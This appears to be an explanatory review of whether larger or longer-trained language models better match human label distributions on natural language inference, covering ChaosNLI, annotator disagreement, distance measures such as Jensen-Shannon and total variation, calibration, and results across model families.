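# Whether language models match human label distributions better as they grow and train longer

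## What human label distributions are and how a language model produces one

People who label the same text often disagree, and a language model can assign a probability to each of the same labels. Researchers can compare these probabilities with the share of people who chose each label, and test whether the two get closer as the model grows and trains on more text. Published results conflict. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) found no reliable gain from size, while *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) found a clear gain.

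Both studies use natural language inference (NLI), a task in which an annotator reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). For example, 100 people labelled the premise "of course you could annex Cuba but they wouldn't like that a bit" paired with the hypothesis "Annexing Cuba is a great idea". Of these, 69 chose contradiction, 31 chose neutral and nobody chose entailment.

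Those shares, 0.69, 0.31 and 0, are the item's human label distribution. If nᵢ of n annotators choose label i, the label's share is pᵢ = nᵢ / n. Most benchmarks keep only the majority label, here contradiction, and drop the other 31 votes. A model's label distribution is the three probabilities it assigns to the labels for the same item. This distribution can be far from the human one even when the model's most probable label matches the majority, as when a model gives contradiction a probability of 0.99 and the human share is 0.69.

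### Why annotators split

Machine learning researchers have traditionally treated minority votes as noise. Plank (2022) argued against this in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* and proposed the term "human label variation" for cases where two or more answers are plausible. Plank avoided "disagreement" because it implies that the competing views cannot all hold, and kept "error" for things like slips of attention. The Cuba item looks like variation because its premise states that some people would object, but not how much the objection should count. As Madaan and colleagues point out, the right label therefore depends on an attitude towards Cuba that the text does not supply.

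Much of the variation in NLI labels comes from the sentences themselves. In *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, Jiang and de Marneffe (2022) sorted the likely causes of disagreement in 450 items, each with 100 labels, into ten categories. The most common was an inference that is probable but not certain. In one item, a speaker calls something absurd and Sir James nods. For the hypothesis that Sir James thinks it absurd, 63 annotators chose entailment, 35 neutral and 2 contradiction. Other disagreements arise because the instructions don't specify how to interpret an item, for example whether "Mughal Prime Minister" refers to the same man in the premise and the hypothesis (24 entailment, 45 neutral, 31 contradiction).

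Jiang and de Marneffe also noticed that a share can mean two different things. In the Sir James example, each annotator may feel roughly 63% sure, so the split reflects a doubt they all have. When an item has two readings, annotators may each feel certain but choose different readings, and the share then describes the group but no individual annotator. We cannot tell these cases apart from vote counts alone.

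Values and personal experience affect labels more when annotators judge whether a comment is toxic or which of two replies is better. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) treats disagreement as signal when annotators must consult their own beliefs, and as noise when it comes from inattention or vague guidelines. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two preference datasets in which annotators disagreed on over 30% of examples. The analysis attributed fewer than a quarter of those disagreements to pure error.

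*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) measures annotation error in NLI more directly. Four annotators labelled 500 items and wrote a one-sentence reason for every label. At least a month later, the same four judged all the reasons, including their own, without being told who had written them. They declined to endorse 221 of their own 1,933 reasons. Of the 878 distinct item-label pairs, 129 lost the support of everyone who had proposed them, so about 15% of the labels were errors in the later judgement of the annotators who gave them. With those labels removed, the average item still had 1.5 labels, down from 1.76.

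Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, used the same data to separate the effects of item difficulty, annotators' stable habits and momentary lapses, and found all three. When labels were compared with the consensus label, the item had the largest effect, with a standard deviation of 0.74 on the log-odds scale, compared with 0.30 for annotators and 0.22 for labelling rounds. When labels were compared with each annotator's own later judgement, the annotator had the largest effect (1.19) and the item had almost none (0.05). Chew and colleagues conclude that the disagreement is systematic and not random. However, their estimate of the annotator effect rests on four people, and it doesn't show how careless paid crowdworkers might be.

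### How Nie and colleagues built ChaosNLI

The Cuba item comes from ChaosNLI, a dataset that Nie and colleagues collected from such a crowd. It holds 464,500 labels, 100 for each of 4,645 items, from workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Nie and colleagues couldn't use the usual quality check, agreement between annotators, because they wanted to measure disagreement. Instead, they checked quality with easy items on which more than 95% of 50 earlier annotators had agreed.

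New workers had to label five easy items correctly, then labeled 10 to 12 more as training, with corrections. After that, about one item in ten was a hidden check. Workers who fell below 75% on the training or check items, or missed four checks in a row, could not continue. For the SNLI and MNLI items, 39.9% of workers failed the entry test and 14.1% were blocked at later stages. Those who stayed settled at around 92% accuracy on the easy items. That error rate can explain a few stray votes in a hundred, but probably not 31. The instructions also told unsure workers to pick whichever label seemed best, so a vote may record a firm opinion or a nearly random guess.

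The selection of items matters as much as the screening. ChaosNLI takes 1,514 items from SNLI, a corpus whose premises are image captions, and 1,599 from MNLI, which draws on speech, fiction, government websites and other genres. Each of these items already had five labels, and Nie and colleagues took only those on which exactly three of the five annotators had agreed. That is roughly 15% of each corpus's development set, the portion researchers hold back from training to check progress. The remaining 1,532 items were not filtered for disagreement. They are the whole development set of an abductive inference benchmark, in which the annotator reads the start and end of a short story and picks the more likely of two events in between.

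In a pilot, Nie and colleagues collected 50 new labels for each of 100 SNLI items on which all five original annotators had agreed. Entropy is 0 when everyone chooses the same label and rises as votes spread out. It averaged 0.31 for these items, compared with 0.80 for the filtered SNLI items in ChaosNLI. The gap between a model's label distribution and people's on the SNLI and MNLI parts of ChaosNLI is therefore much better evidence about the model's behaviour on contested items than about inference in general.

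With 100 labels, the majority label changed for 25% of the SNLI items, 32% of the MNLI items and 11% of the abductive ones. The changed items make up about 4% of the full SNLI development set and about 5% of the full MNLI one. In one item, the premise is that a woman sits on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. Three of the original five labels were entailment, but 93 of the new 100 were neutral.

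The majority label from a small panel can differ from the label most people would choose. If 31% of people would call the Cuba item neutral, a panel of five would still have a neutral majority about 18% of the time. Even ChaosNLI, with 100 labels per item, only estimates the human distribution. The standard error of that 31% share would be √(0.31 × 0.69 / 100), or about 4.6 percentage points.

### Models, parameters and training

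A language model takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it. Llama 3.1, a family of models from Meta that Madaan and colleagues tested, comes in versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Pretraining sets the parameters by training the model to predict tokens in an enormous body of text, and the number of training tokens measures how much text the model has processed. Madaan and colleagues also trained two models of their own, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, on 2 trillion tokens each.

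Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in pretraining, and it rises with both parameters and tokens. A fixed compute budget can therefore train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2026) uses a suite of 85 models designed to look for the best balance of model size and text at each budget from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations, and then compares across budgets.

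A base model has only been pretrained. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, targeted dataset, such as labelled NLI pairs. Post-trained models, which include chatbots, have been trained further to follow instructions, give answers that human raters prefer, or reason. A few-shot prompt places a few solved examples before the new item, without changing the model's parameters. Madaan and colleagues found that on most NLI benchmarks, base models had poor accuracy with no examples and improved sharply with one.

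### Four ways to get a distribution out of a model

Nie and colleagues took each model's label distribution from the output layer of a fine-tuned classifier. They trained models such as BERT and RoBERTa, which are small by present standards, on more than 900,000 sentence pairs from SNLI and MNLI. The output layer gives each label a score zᵢ, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities: qᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Training pushes the probabilities towards the one label recorded for each pair, so it rewards certainty even where people would split 69 to 31.

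Madaan and colleagues did not use fine-tuning. They presented each item to the model as a multiple-choice question and looked up the probability of each answer letter as the next token. Suppose the letters for entailment, neutral and contradiction get 0.05, 0.15 and 0.30, with the other 0.50 spread over the rest of the vocabulary. Dividing each by their sum gives 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. This takes a single pass per item, but it requires access to the probabilities, which companies often restrict. Lee, An and Thorne (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Capture Dissenting Human Voices?*, worked with only the five most probable tokens, so the probabilities of the other tokens were unknown. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) notes that the probabilities also tend to concentrate on a few answers, far more than human opinions do.

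Repeated sampling gets around the access problem by asking the model the same question many times and counting the answers. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) sampled Claude 3 and Mistral-Large 23 times per question, to match the average number of human raters. The counts are subject to sampling error, as in a poll. One method in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) draws only five answers, so each answer's share must be a multiple of 20%. The shares also depend on temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens the probabilities before each draw. At a temperature of 1, with the same prompt and no other restriction, the shares should converge on the answer-letter probabilities as the number of samples grows. Lower temperatures inflate the share of the most likely answer.

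Finally, a researcher can ask the model for percentages and use the numbers it writes as the distribution. Unlike letter probabilities and repeated samples, which record how the model itself answers, these percentages are an estimate of how a group of people would answer.

A language model's token probabilities can differ greatly from the percentages it writes when asked for a distribution. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) showed this with a biased coin. The prompt gave the coin's bias and asked for a simulated flip. The probabilities of "H" and "T" were far from the stated bias, while written percentages were much closer to it. On survey questions and book preferences, GPT-4's written percentages matched human responses better than a uniform distribution did, but its raw token probabilities matched them worse. *Evaluating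 LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) found a similar gap for travel destinations. Repeated requests for one destination gave a nearly degenerate distribution, while a single request for percentages covered 34 or 35 places. The models Meister and colleagues tested were all post-trained, so the coin result may not hold for base models.

Studies of scale use different methods, and some combine two. For example, *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tests 45 models on 20 datasets, including ChaosNLI, and chooses the method by model type.

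| Study | Models | Source of the model label distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Fine-tuned classifiers | Output layer |
| Lee and colleagues | Mostly instruction-tuned models | Probabilities of answer numbers for some, repeated sampling for others |
| Madaan and colleagues | Base models | Probabilities of answer letters |
| Hu and colleagues | Base and post-trained models | Probabilities of answer letters for base models, written percentages for post-trained ones |
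| Ziems and colleagues | Mainly base models | Probabilities of answer options |

Hu and colleagues switched to written percentages for post-trained models because these worked better than token probabilities in their own tests. As a result, a base model and its post-trained version differ both in training and in how their label distributions are obtained. How much the method matters seems to vary by model. Lee and colleagues compared answer probabilities with repeated sampling on nine models, using the same style of prompt and a sample of ChaosNLI items. For Stable Vicuna, a 13-billion-parameter chat model, the distance from the human labels rose from 0.33 with answer probabilities to 0.50 with repeated sampling, on a scale of 0 to 1. That increase was larger than the gap between the best and worst models under answer probabilities. For the other eight models, the distance changed by less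 than 0.02.

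## What counts as agreement between two distributions

Lee and colleagues report two Jensen-Shannon distances for Stable Vicuna, 0.33 and 0.50. The total variation distances for the same answers are 0.38 and 0.57. Researchers use several such measures, two of which share an abbreviation, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing which formula produced it.

To compare them, suppose people label an item entailment, neutral and contradiction in proportions of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10. A confident model gives these labels 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, so it has the same top label as people and ranks all three in the same order. A uniform guess gives each label one third for every item.

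### Four measures of the gap

Total variation distance is the simplest. With p for the human label distribution and q for the model's, it is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

The confident model's probabilities differ from people's by 0.40, 0.32 and 0.08, and half their sum is 0.40. The uniform guess differs by 0.17, 0.07 and 0.23, which gives 0.23. In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) chose this measure partly because it is in plain units of probability. It equals the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any set of labels. For the confident model, that set is entailment alone, which has a probability of 0.90 under the model and 0.50 among people.

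KL divergence measures how badly the model's probabilities predict the votes:

KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

KL divergence builds on the loss −ln qᵢ, where i is the label that a randomly picked annotator chose. The loss is small if the model gave that label a high probability. KL divergence is the model's average loss minus the lowest possible average, which a model reaches by predicting p itself. The confident model's average loss is 1.45 and the minimum is 0.94, so its KL divergence is 0.51. The uniform guess has an average loss of 1.10 and a KL divergence of 0.16. KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, and swapping p and q changes the confident model's value from 0.51 to 0.37.

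KL divergence has no upper limit. If the model moved to 0.99, 0.008 and 0.002, its total variation distance would rise only from 0.40 to 0.49, but its KL divergence would triple to 1.61. Real models make errors like this. *Chaos NLI*, the repository for the dataset of Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), lists an abductive item on which people split 50 to 50 and BERT-large gave one answer a probability of 99.99%. The KL divergence for that item is about 3.9, and a few such items can dominate an average.

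Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing each distribution with their midpoint, m = ½(p + q):

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

The midpoint gives each label at least half the probability that p or q gives it, so no ratio inside the logarithm can exceed 2 and Jensen-Shannon divergence cannot exceed ln 2, about 0.69. Swapping p and q doesn't change the value. For the confident model, the midpoint is 0.70, 0.24 and 0.06, the two KL terms are 0.087 and 0.116, and their average is 0.10. Jensen-Shannon distance is the square root of this, 0.32. Taking the square root makes it a metric, so the distance from A to C is never more than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C.

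| Measure | Confident model | Uniform guess | Highest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 0.40 | 0.23 | 1 |
| KL divergence | 0.51 | 0.16 | none |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.69 |
| Jensen-Shannon distance | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.83 |

The uniform guess is closer to people on all four measures, although it contains no information about the item. The confident model has the right favourite but overstates its share by 0.40, and none of the measures gives extra credit for the right favourite. The result depends on how contested the item is. If the majority share rose above roughly 0.62, with the remaining votes still split four to one, the confident model would have the smaller total variation distance.

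Lee and colleagues found that Jensen-Shannon distance and total variation distance moved together across their models, and suggested that one of them might be enough. That is mostly right, but the two measures can rank models differently when the scores are close. With answer-number probabilities on their ChaosNLI sample, the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5 was closer to the human distributions than the 11-billion one on Jensen-Shannon distance (0.253 against 0.258) but farther from them on total variation distance (0.282 against 0.277). Claims about the effect of model size shouldn't rest on differences this small.

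### Divergence and distance under one abbreviation

Papers abbreviate both Jensen-Shannon divergence and Jensen-Shannon distance as JSD. The confident model has a divergence of 0.10 and a distance of 0.32, so a reader who confuses the two could mistake a change of formula for a threefold improvement.

Nie and colleagues give the formula for their measure, the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Madaan and colleagues write "divergence" and describe their measure as symmetric and bounded between 0 and 1, which is true of both. They also say that they follow Nie and colleagues, compare their scores with the earlier BERT ones, and take their human-human reference from the earlier paper. Those comparisons are valid only if they took the square root too, so they probably used the distance. The chance baseline would show which one they used, because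 a uniform guess on the MNLI part of ChaosNLI scores 0.30 as a distance and about 0.1 as a divergence.

Confusing distance with divergence matters most when comparing models with people. On the MNLI part, the human-human reference is 0.07 as a distance but only about 0.005 as a divergence. A paper that set a model's divergence of 0.10 beside the human distance of 0.07 would make the model look almost human, even though its divergence is about twenty times the human one.

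The base of the logarithm is also ambiguous. With base 2 instead of natural logarithms, the confident model's divergence becomes 0.15 and its distance 0.38. Nie and colleagues say their distance ranges from 0 to 1, and it can reach 1 only in base 2, but their numbers fit natural logarithms better. Entropy in the repository is in base 2 and averages 0.80 for the SNLI part. The KL divergence of a uniform guess should then be log₂ 3 − 0.80 = 0.785 in base 2, or 0.544 in natural logarithms, and they report 0.546. Their Jensen-Shannon figures appear to use natural logarithms as well.

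It is therefore not safe to compare values directly between the two papers. Comparing the direction of change within each paper is safer, because both distance and divergence shrink as a model's distribution moves towards the human one on any single item. Even so, the two measures can rank models differently when averaged over many items. A model with distances of 0.10 and 0.50 on two items has a lower average distance than a model with 0.32 on both (0.30 against 0.32), but a higher average divergence (0.13 against 0.10). Switching measures could reverse a narrow lead in this way, but is unlikely to reverse a large, consistent trend.

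### What the uniform baseline depends on

The uniform baseline, which gives every label the same probability, has a Jensen-Shannon distance from the human labels of 0.32 on the abductive part of ChaosNLI, 0.38 on the SNLI part and 0.30 on the MNLI part. If everyone agreed on every item, the distance would be 0.46 with two labels and 0.56 with three. The distance falls as people split more evenly, so it is low on MNLI because people disagree so much about those items.

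The SNLI and MNLI parts of ChaosNLI were filtered for disagreement, so a uniform guess does much better on them than it would on the full corpora. A model that fails to beat the uniform guess there may still beat it by a wide margin on ordinary inference items. On a benchmark full of easy items, the uniform guess is a weak baseline, and beating it is little evidence that a model is sensitive to disagreement. Hu and colleagues build this comparison into their SimBench score by setting the uniform guess at zero.

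### How close two groups of people come

A perfect score of 0 is not a realistic target, because two groups of annotators would not match each other exactly. To measure the difference, Nie and colleagues collected another 100 labels for each of 200 random items in each part, using workers who had not labelled for the main dataset. The average Jensen-Shannon distance between the two groups was 0.042 on the abductive items, 0.061 on SNLI and 0.070 on MNLI.

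How much of that is real difference between the groups, and how much is the luck of who happened to answer? For small gaps, Jensen-Shannon divergence is close to a weighted sum of squares:

JS(p, q) ≈ ⅛ Σᵢ (pᵢ − qᵢ)² / mᵢ

Suppose both groups have n members and come from one population, in which a share tᵢ would choose label i. The difference between the groups' shares for that label averages zero, with variance 2tᵢ(1 − tᵢ)/n. Putting this variance in place of the squared difference, and tᵢ in place of mᵢ, gives

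expected JS ≈ ⅛ Σᵢ 2(1 − tᵢ)/n = (C − 1)/(4n)

where C is the number of labels. The population shares have dropped out, so the noise is about the same however people split, provided that every label gets at least a few votes.

With n = 100, the expected divergence is 0.0025 for two labels and 0.005 for three, and the square roots are 0.050 and 0.071. But Nie and colleagues take the square root of each divergence before averaging, which gives a lower value than taking the root of the average. In this approximation, the distance multiplied by 2√n (here 20) follows a chi distribution with C − 1 degrees of freedom. The mean of that distribution is 0.80 for two labels and 1.25 for three, so the expected distances are 0.040 and 0.063.

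Sampling noise alone would produce the observed 0.042 and 0.061. The 0.070 on MNLI is 0.007 higher than expected, which is probably not chance, because the average over 200 items should vary by only about 0.002. The two groups may have differed slightly on MNLI, or the approximation may be less accurate when some labels have very few votes. Either way, the human-human reference for groups of 100 is close to pure sampling noise.

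A model can score better than the reference. If it stated the population shares exactly, the only noise would come from the 100 human votes, and its expected distance would be smaller than the reference by a factor of √2, about 0.028 with two labels and 0.044 with three. The reference also depends on the size of the groups. With three labels, two groups of 20 would differ by about 0.14, so a model could match the agreement between small groups and still be well short of the agreement between large ones.

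As a baseline, Baan and colleagues drew 20 of the 100 votes for each SNLI item and compared their label shares with those of the full 100. For the worked example, the total variation distance between the two would typically be about 0.10. RoBERTa, fine-tuned on SNLI, averaged 0.26 across the SNLI part. Because the 20 votes are among the 100, the comparison somewhat understates the 20-vote distance, but not by enough to explain the gap.

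*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) uses the same idea to express a model's error as an equivalent number of human labels. The squared error between m random human labels and the full distribution averages (1 − Σᵢ pᵢ²)/m. Dividing 1 − Σᵢ pᵢ² by a model's squared error therefore gives the number of human labels that would do equally well. In the worked example, 1 − Σᵢ pᵢ² is 0.58. The confident model has a squared error of 0.27, so it does as well as about two human labels. The uniform guess has a squared error of 0.087, which is equivalent to nearly seven.

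Li and colleagues applied this to a panel of 32 language models on the three parts of ChaosNLI. Each model gave one label per item, and the share of models choosing each label served as the panel's distribution. The panel was worth between 2.3 and 3.8 human labels, depending on the part. Because the models tend to err in the same direction, adding more like them would help very little, and the projected limit is about four human labels.

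### Whether a model separates contested items from clear ones

The uniform guess does well on contested items, but it gives the same answer for every item, so it can't help someone decide which items need more human labels. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses variance correlation alongside distance.

Variance correlation is the Pearson correlation, across items, between the variance of the human labels and the variance of the model's prediction. It applies to yes-or-no labels. If a share p of annotators says yes, the variance of the human labels is p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when people split evenly and is 0 when they all agree. The same formula gives the model's variance from its probability of yes. The correlation is high when the model is least certain on the items that divide people most. A task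 with three labels, such as NLI, becomes three yes-or-no questions. A model that always guesses uniformly has the same variance on every item, so its correlation is undefined.

Ni and colleagues show with small examples that the two measures can disagree. Suppose 40% of people say yes to one item and 50% to another, and a model predicts 10% and 20%. The correlation between their variances is perfect because the second item has the higher variance for both the people and the model, yet both predictions are 30 points too low. The correlation also ignores which side people favour, since shares of 20% and 80% have the same variance.

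Predictions can also be close to the human shares but put the items in the wrong order. If the human shares for two items are 33% and 40%, predictions of 40% and 33% are off by only 7 points each but reverse the order. Predictions of 15% and 40% are off by 9 points on average but get the order right. With only two items, the correlation must be 1 or −1, so these examples illustrate the logic more than the size of the effect.

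Ni and colleagues compute variance correlation on random samples of 1,000 items, where some items divide people and others don't. On a second sample, made up only of items with a minority share between one third and one half, they drop variance correlation and keep the distance measure, because human disagreement varies little across those items. The filtered SNLI and MNLI parts of ChaosNLI have the same problem to a lesser degree, so they are a poor test of whether a model can tell which items people disagree on.

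### Accuracy and calibration

Accuracy measures only whether the model's most probable label is the majority label. In the worked example, the confident model is counted as correct, and it would also be correct with probabilities of 0.51, 0.39 and 0.10, which almost match people. On the MNLI part, DistilBERT had the lowest accuracy of the nine models that Nie and colleagues tested, but also the lowest KL divergence.

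Majority labels can be unstable even when distributions agree. When Nie and colleagues compared their two groups of 100 annotators, the majority labels matched on 97% of the abductive items, 94% of the SNLI items and 86% of the MNLI items. On an item that splits 48 to 46, a few votes can change the majority label while the distribution barely changes.

Calibration measures how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. In a calibrated model, for example, 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are correct, where "correct" normally means matching the majority label. The usual score, expected calibration error, sorts items into bins by the model's highest probability. It takes the absolute difference between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, then averages these differences, weighting each bin by its number of items.

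Baan and colleagues argue that matching confidence to accuracy is the wrong target when people disagree. An oracle that outputs the exact human distribution for every item always ranks the majority label first, so its accuracy is 100%. Its confidence is lower than that wherever people split, and calibration error counts the difference as a mistake. On the SNLI part of ChaosNLI, the oracle had a calibration error of 0.25, worse than RoBERTa's 0.14. To remove the error, the oracle would have to raise the majority label's probability above the share of people who chose it, and its output would no longer match the human distribution.

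The conflict is clearer in the worked example, where every item in a large batch has human label shares of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10, but the most common label varies between items.

| Prediction | Accuracy | Calibration error | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle (0.50, 0.40, 0.10) | 100% | 0.50 | 0 |
| Confident model (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) | 100% | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Uniform guess, ties broken at random | 33% | 0 | 0.23 |

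The uniform guess is perfectly calibrated because it gives each label a probability of one third and is right a third of the time. The oracle is the only one of the three predictors that matches the human label distributions, but it is the worst calibrated.

Baan and colleagues propose comparing the model's distribution with the human label distribution for each item. Total variation distance is their strictest test. They add the difference in entropy, which shows whether the model is overconfident or underconfident, and a check on whether it ranks all the labels in the same order as people do. This approach needs many labels per item, and they acknowledge that the distribution from one population may not hold for another. Calibration against a single label still makes sense when an item has one right answer and the minority votes are mistakes, but most ChaosNLI items are not like that.

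The difference matters in practice because temperature scaling, a common fix for calibration, improves agreement with people much less. It divides a classifier's scores by a constant before the softmax, which softens every prediction. With a constant of 2, chosen on the test items themselves to give the method its best chance, RoBERTa's calibration error on the SNLI part fell from 0.14 to 0.03, but its average total variation distance fell only from 0.26 to 0.22.

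Softening a model's probabilities improves its match with people on some items and worsens it on others. With the same constant, the confident model's probabilities become 0.69, 0.21 and 0.10, and its distance from people in the worked example drops from 0.40 to 0.19. On another item, where people split 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, the same change would turn a perfect match into a gap of 0.21. Baan and colleagues found that temperature scaling gave RoBERTa fewer very bad misses but also fewer near-perfect matches. A model's average distance can therefore fall because it is less confident on every item, even if it is no better at identifying which items divide people. Temperature scaling cannot change the order of the labels, so RoBERTa ranked all three as people did on 62% of items both before and after.

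## Whether models with more parameters agree better on inference judgements

Larger models usually match human label distributions more closely than smaller models from the same family. Across families, parameter count predicts this poorly, and some models with 3 billion parameters match human labels more closely than others with 175 billion. Most of the evidence comes from three studies that used ChaosNLI, and their conclusions conflict more than their scores do.

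A family is a group of models that one developer built in much the same way at several sizes, such as the three Llama 3.1 models. Comparing models within a family keeps most things other than size fixed. Models from different families also differ in training text, design and any later training, so a gap between them may have nothing to do with size.

### BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa in two sizes

Nie and colleagues fine-tuned the base and large versions of BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa. The large versions have about 340 to 355 million parameters, roughly three times as many as the base versions. The table gives each model's base score before its large score. A lower score means a closer match to the human label distribution.

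| Model and measure | Abductive items | SNLI items | MNLI items |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jensen-Shannon distance | 0.321 → 0.306 | 0.235 → 0.230 | 0.306 → 0.315 |
| XLNet, Jensen-Shannon distance | 0.268 → 0.228 | 0.233 → 0.226 | 0.307 → 0.312 |
| RoBERTa, Jensen-Shannon distance | 0.239 → 0.213 | 0.229 → 0.221 | 0.307 → 0.311 |
| Uniform guess, Jensen-Shannon distance | 0.321 | 0.383 | 0.302 |
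| BERT, KL divergence | 3.798 → 3.800 | 0.481 → 0.502 | 0.720 → 0.845 |
| XLNet, KL divergence | 1.021 → 1.817 | 0.512 → 0.505 | 0.793 → 0.882 |
| RoBERTa, KL divergence | 0.827 → 1.390 | 0.505 → 0.494 | 0.781 → 0.870 |
| Uniform guess, KL divergence | 0.406 | 0.546 | 0.356 |

All three large models had a lower Jensen-Shannon distance from the human label distributions than their base versions on abductive and SNLI items, which made up six of the nine comparisons. On MNLI, all three had a higher distance than their base versions, and none of the six models beat a uniform guess. From base to large, XLNet's distance on the abductive items fell by 0.040 and RoBERTa's by 0.027, while every change on SNLI and MNLI was smaller than 0.01.

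Changes that small may not be real, and Nie and colleagues give no margins of error. If the change from base to large varied between items with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average over the 1,599 MNLI items would have a standard error of 0.0025, and RoBERTa's rise of 0.004 would be less than two standard errors. Fine-tuning the same model from a different random start would add more variation. A real effect on MNLI is more likely because all three families changed in the same direction, although they were trained on the same pairs and so are not fully independent.

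Large models did worse on KL divergence in seven of the nine comparisons, though BERT's increase on the abductive items was negligible. XLNet and RoBERTa had their biggest increases on the abductive items, where their Jensen-Shannon distances had fallen most. So the large versions were closer to people on average, but their confident misses were more frequent or more extreme.

Each large model chose the majority label more often than its base version on all three parts of ChaosNLI. On the MNLI part, RoBERTa chose it 59% of the time in the base version and 64% in the large version, but the large version's predictions were slightly further from the human label distribution.

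Some of the improvement with size on the abductive items may come from training settings that suited the large models better. Nie and colleagues chose settings such as the learning rate by checking results on the abductive development set, which is also the set they scored. For BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa, they searched only with the large versions and gave the base versions the same settings. The SNLI and MNLI comparisons don't have this problem, because for those Nie and colleagues used settings that each model's developers recommended.

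Their heading for these results, "Large models are not always better", is fair. Four years later, Madaan and colleagues reported the opposite trend and said the earlier work had found that better or larger models do not have more similar distributions. On size, that description fits the MNLI items and most of the KL scores, but not the Jensen-Shannon distances on SNLI and the abductive items, even though both papers use a Jensen-Shannon score as their main measure.

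The claim about better models has more support, at least on MNLI. Of the nine models that Nie and colleagues tested, BERT-base had the lowest distance from the human label distributions on MNLI and the second-lowest accuracy. But even on MNLI, distance did not rise steadily with size. DistilBERT, a compressed BERT with fewer parameters than BERT-base, had a distance of 0.313, between those of BERT-base and BERT-large.

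### Instruction-tuned models up to 175 billion parameters

Lee and colleagues extended the comparison to models up to about 500 times as large as BERT-large. They tested nine models that had been post-trained to follow written instructions, without fine-tuning them separately on the task. The nine included three Flan-T5 models from Google, with 780 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters, and two OPT-IML models from Meta, with 1.3 billion and 30 billion. The largest were two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, which Lee and colleagues list at 175 billion parameters each.

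The table shows Jensen-Shannon distances on the full ChaosNLI parts and on the 100 items whose human labels had the highest entropy. Lee and colleagues used repeated sampling for Flan-T5 and the probabilities of the answer numbers for the other two models, because those methods had worked better in a pilot.

| Model | Parameters | Abductive items | SNLI items | MNLI items | 100 most disputed items |
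|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 Large | 780 million | 0.228 | 0.341 | 0.299 | 0.256 |
| Flan-T5 XL | 3 billion | 0.166 | 0.255 | 0.272 | 0.268 |
| Flan-T5 XXL | 11 billion | 0.159 | 0.270 | 0.271 | 0.300 |
| Stable Vicuna | 13 billion | 0.310 | 0.390 | 0.303 | 0.189 |
| text-davinci-003 | 175 billion | 0.254 | 0.348 | 0.373 | 0.435 |

Within Flan-T5, nearly all the improvement came from the first increase in size. The average distance over the three full parts fell from 0.289 at 780 million parameters to 0.231 at 3 billion, then stayed level at 0.233 for 11 billion. On SNLI, the 11-billion model was farther from the human label distribution than the 3-billion one. Lee and colleagues found the same reversal when they repeated the test with several wordings of the prompt (0.259 for 11 billion, 0.231 for 3 billion), so the wording of a single prompt probably didn't cause it.

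OPT-IML also improved with size. On samples of 100 items from each part, the 30-billion-parameter model had a lower average distance than the 1.3-billion-parameter one under all three ways of obtaining the model label distribution. The distance fell by 0.021 with answer-number probabilities, but by 0.065 when the models wrote out the label name and Lee and colleagues counted repeated answers.

The trend reversed on the most disputed items, where distance rose with every increase in size, from 0.256 to 0.268 to 0.300 within Flan-T5 and from 0.254 to 0.266 within OPT-IML. The accuracy of the Flan-T5 models meanwhile rose from 44% to 52%. Stable Vicuna had the lowest distance of any model on these items, though it was the least accurate on ChaosNLI as a whole. A model that is always uncertain can have a low distance where people split almost evenly. Lee and colleagues call Stable Vicuna's result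 a coincidence, because it was uncertain about most items whether or not people disagreed.

The trend is also weaker in a smaller dataset. Lee and colleagues used 299 items from an earlier study by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, who had about 50 people rate each inference on a scale instead of choosing one of three labels. The smallest Flan-T5 was not the farthest from the human judgements on these items. However, converting scale ratings into three labels requires cut-off points, so the label shares measure human labelling less directly than those in ChaosNLI.

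Larger models match people better within a family, but the reverse holds in comparisons between families. text-davinci-003 has 16 times as many parameters as the largest Flan-T5, yet its label distributions were farther from people's on every part of ChaosNLI. On MNLI its distance was 0.373, well above the 0.302 of a uniform guess.

Part of that gap could come from using different methods for different models, but it persists when the method is the same. With answer-number probabilities on the 100-item samples, text-davinci-003 had an average distance of 0.330, while the five Flan-T5 and OPT-IML models ranged from 0.253 to 0.294. The older text-davinci-002 had an average distance of 0.282, slightly better than the two smallest of those five models and worse than the other three.

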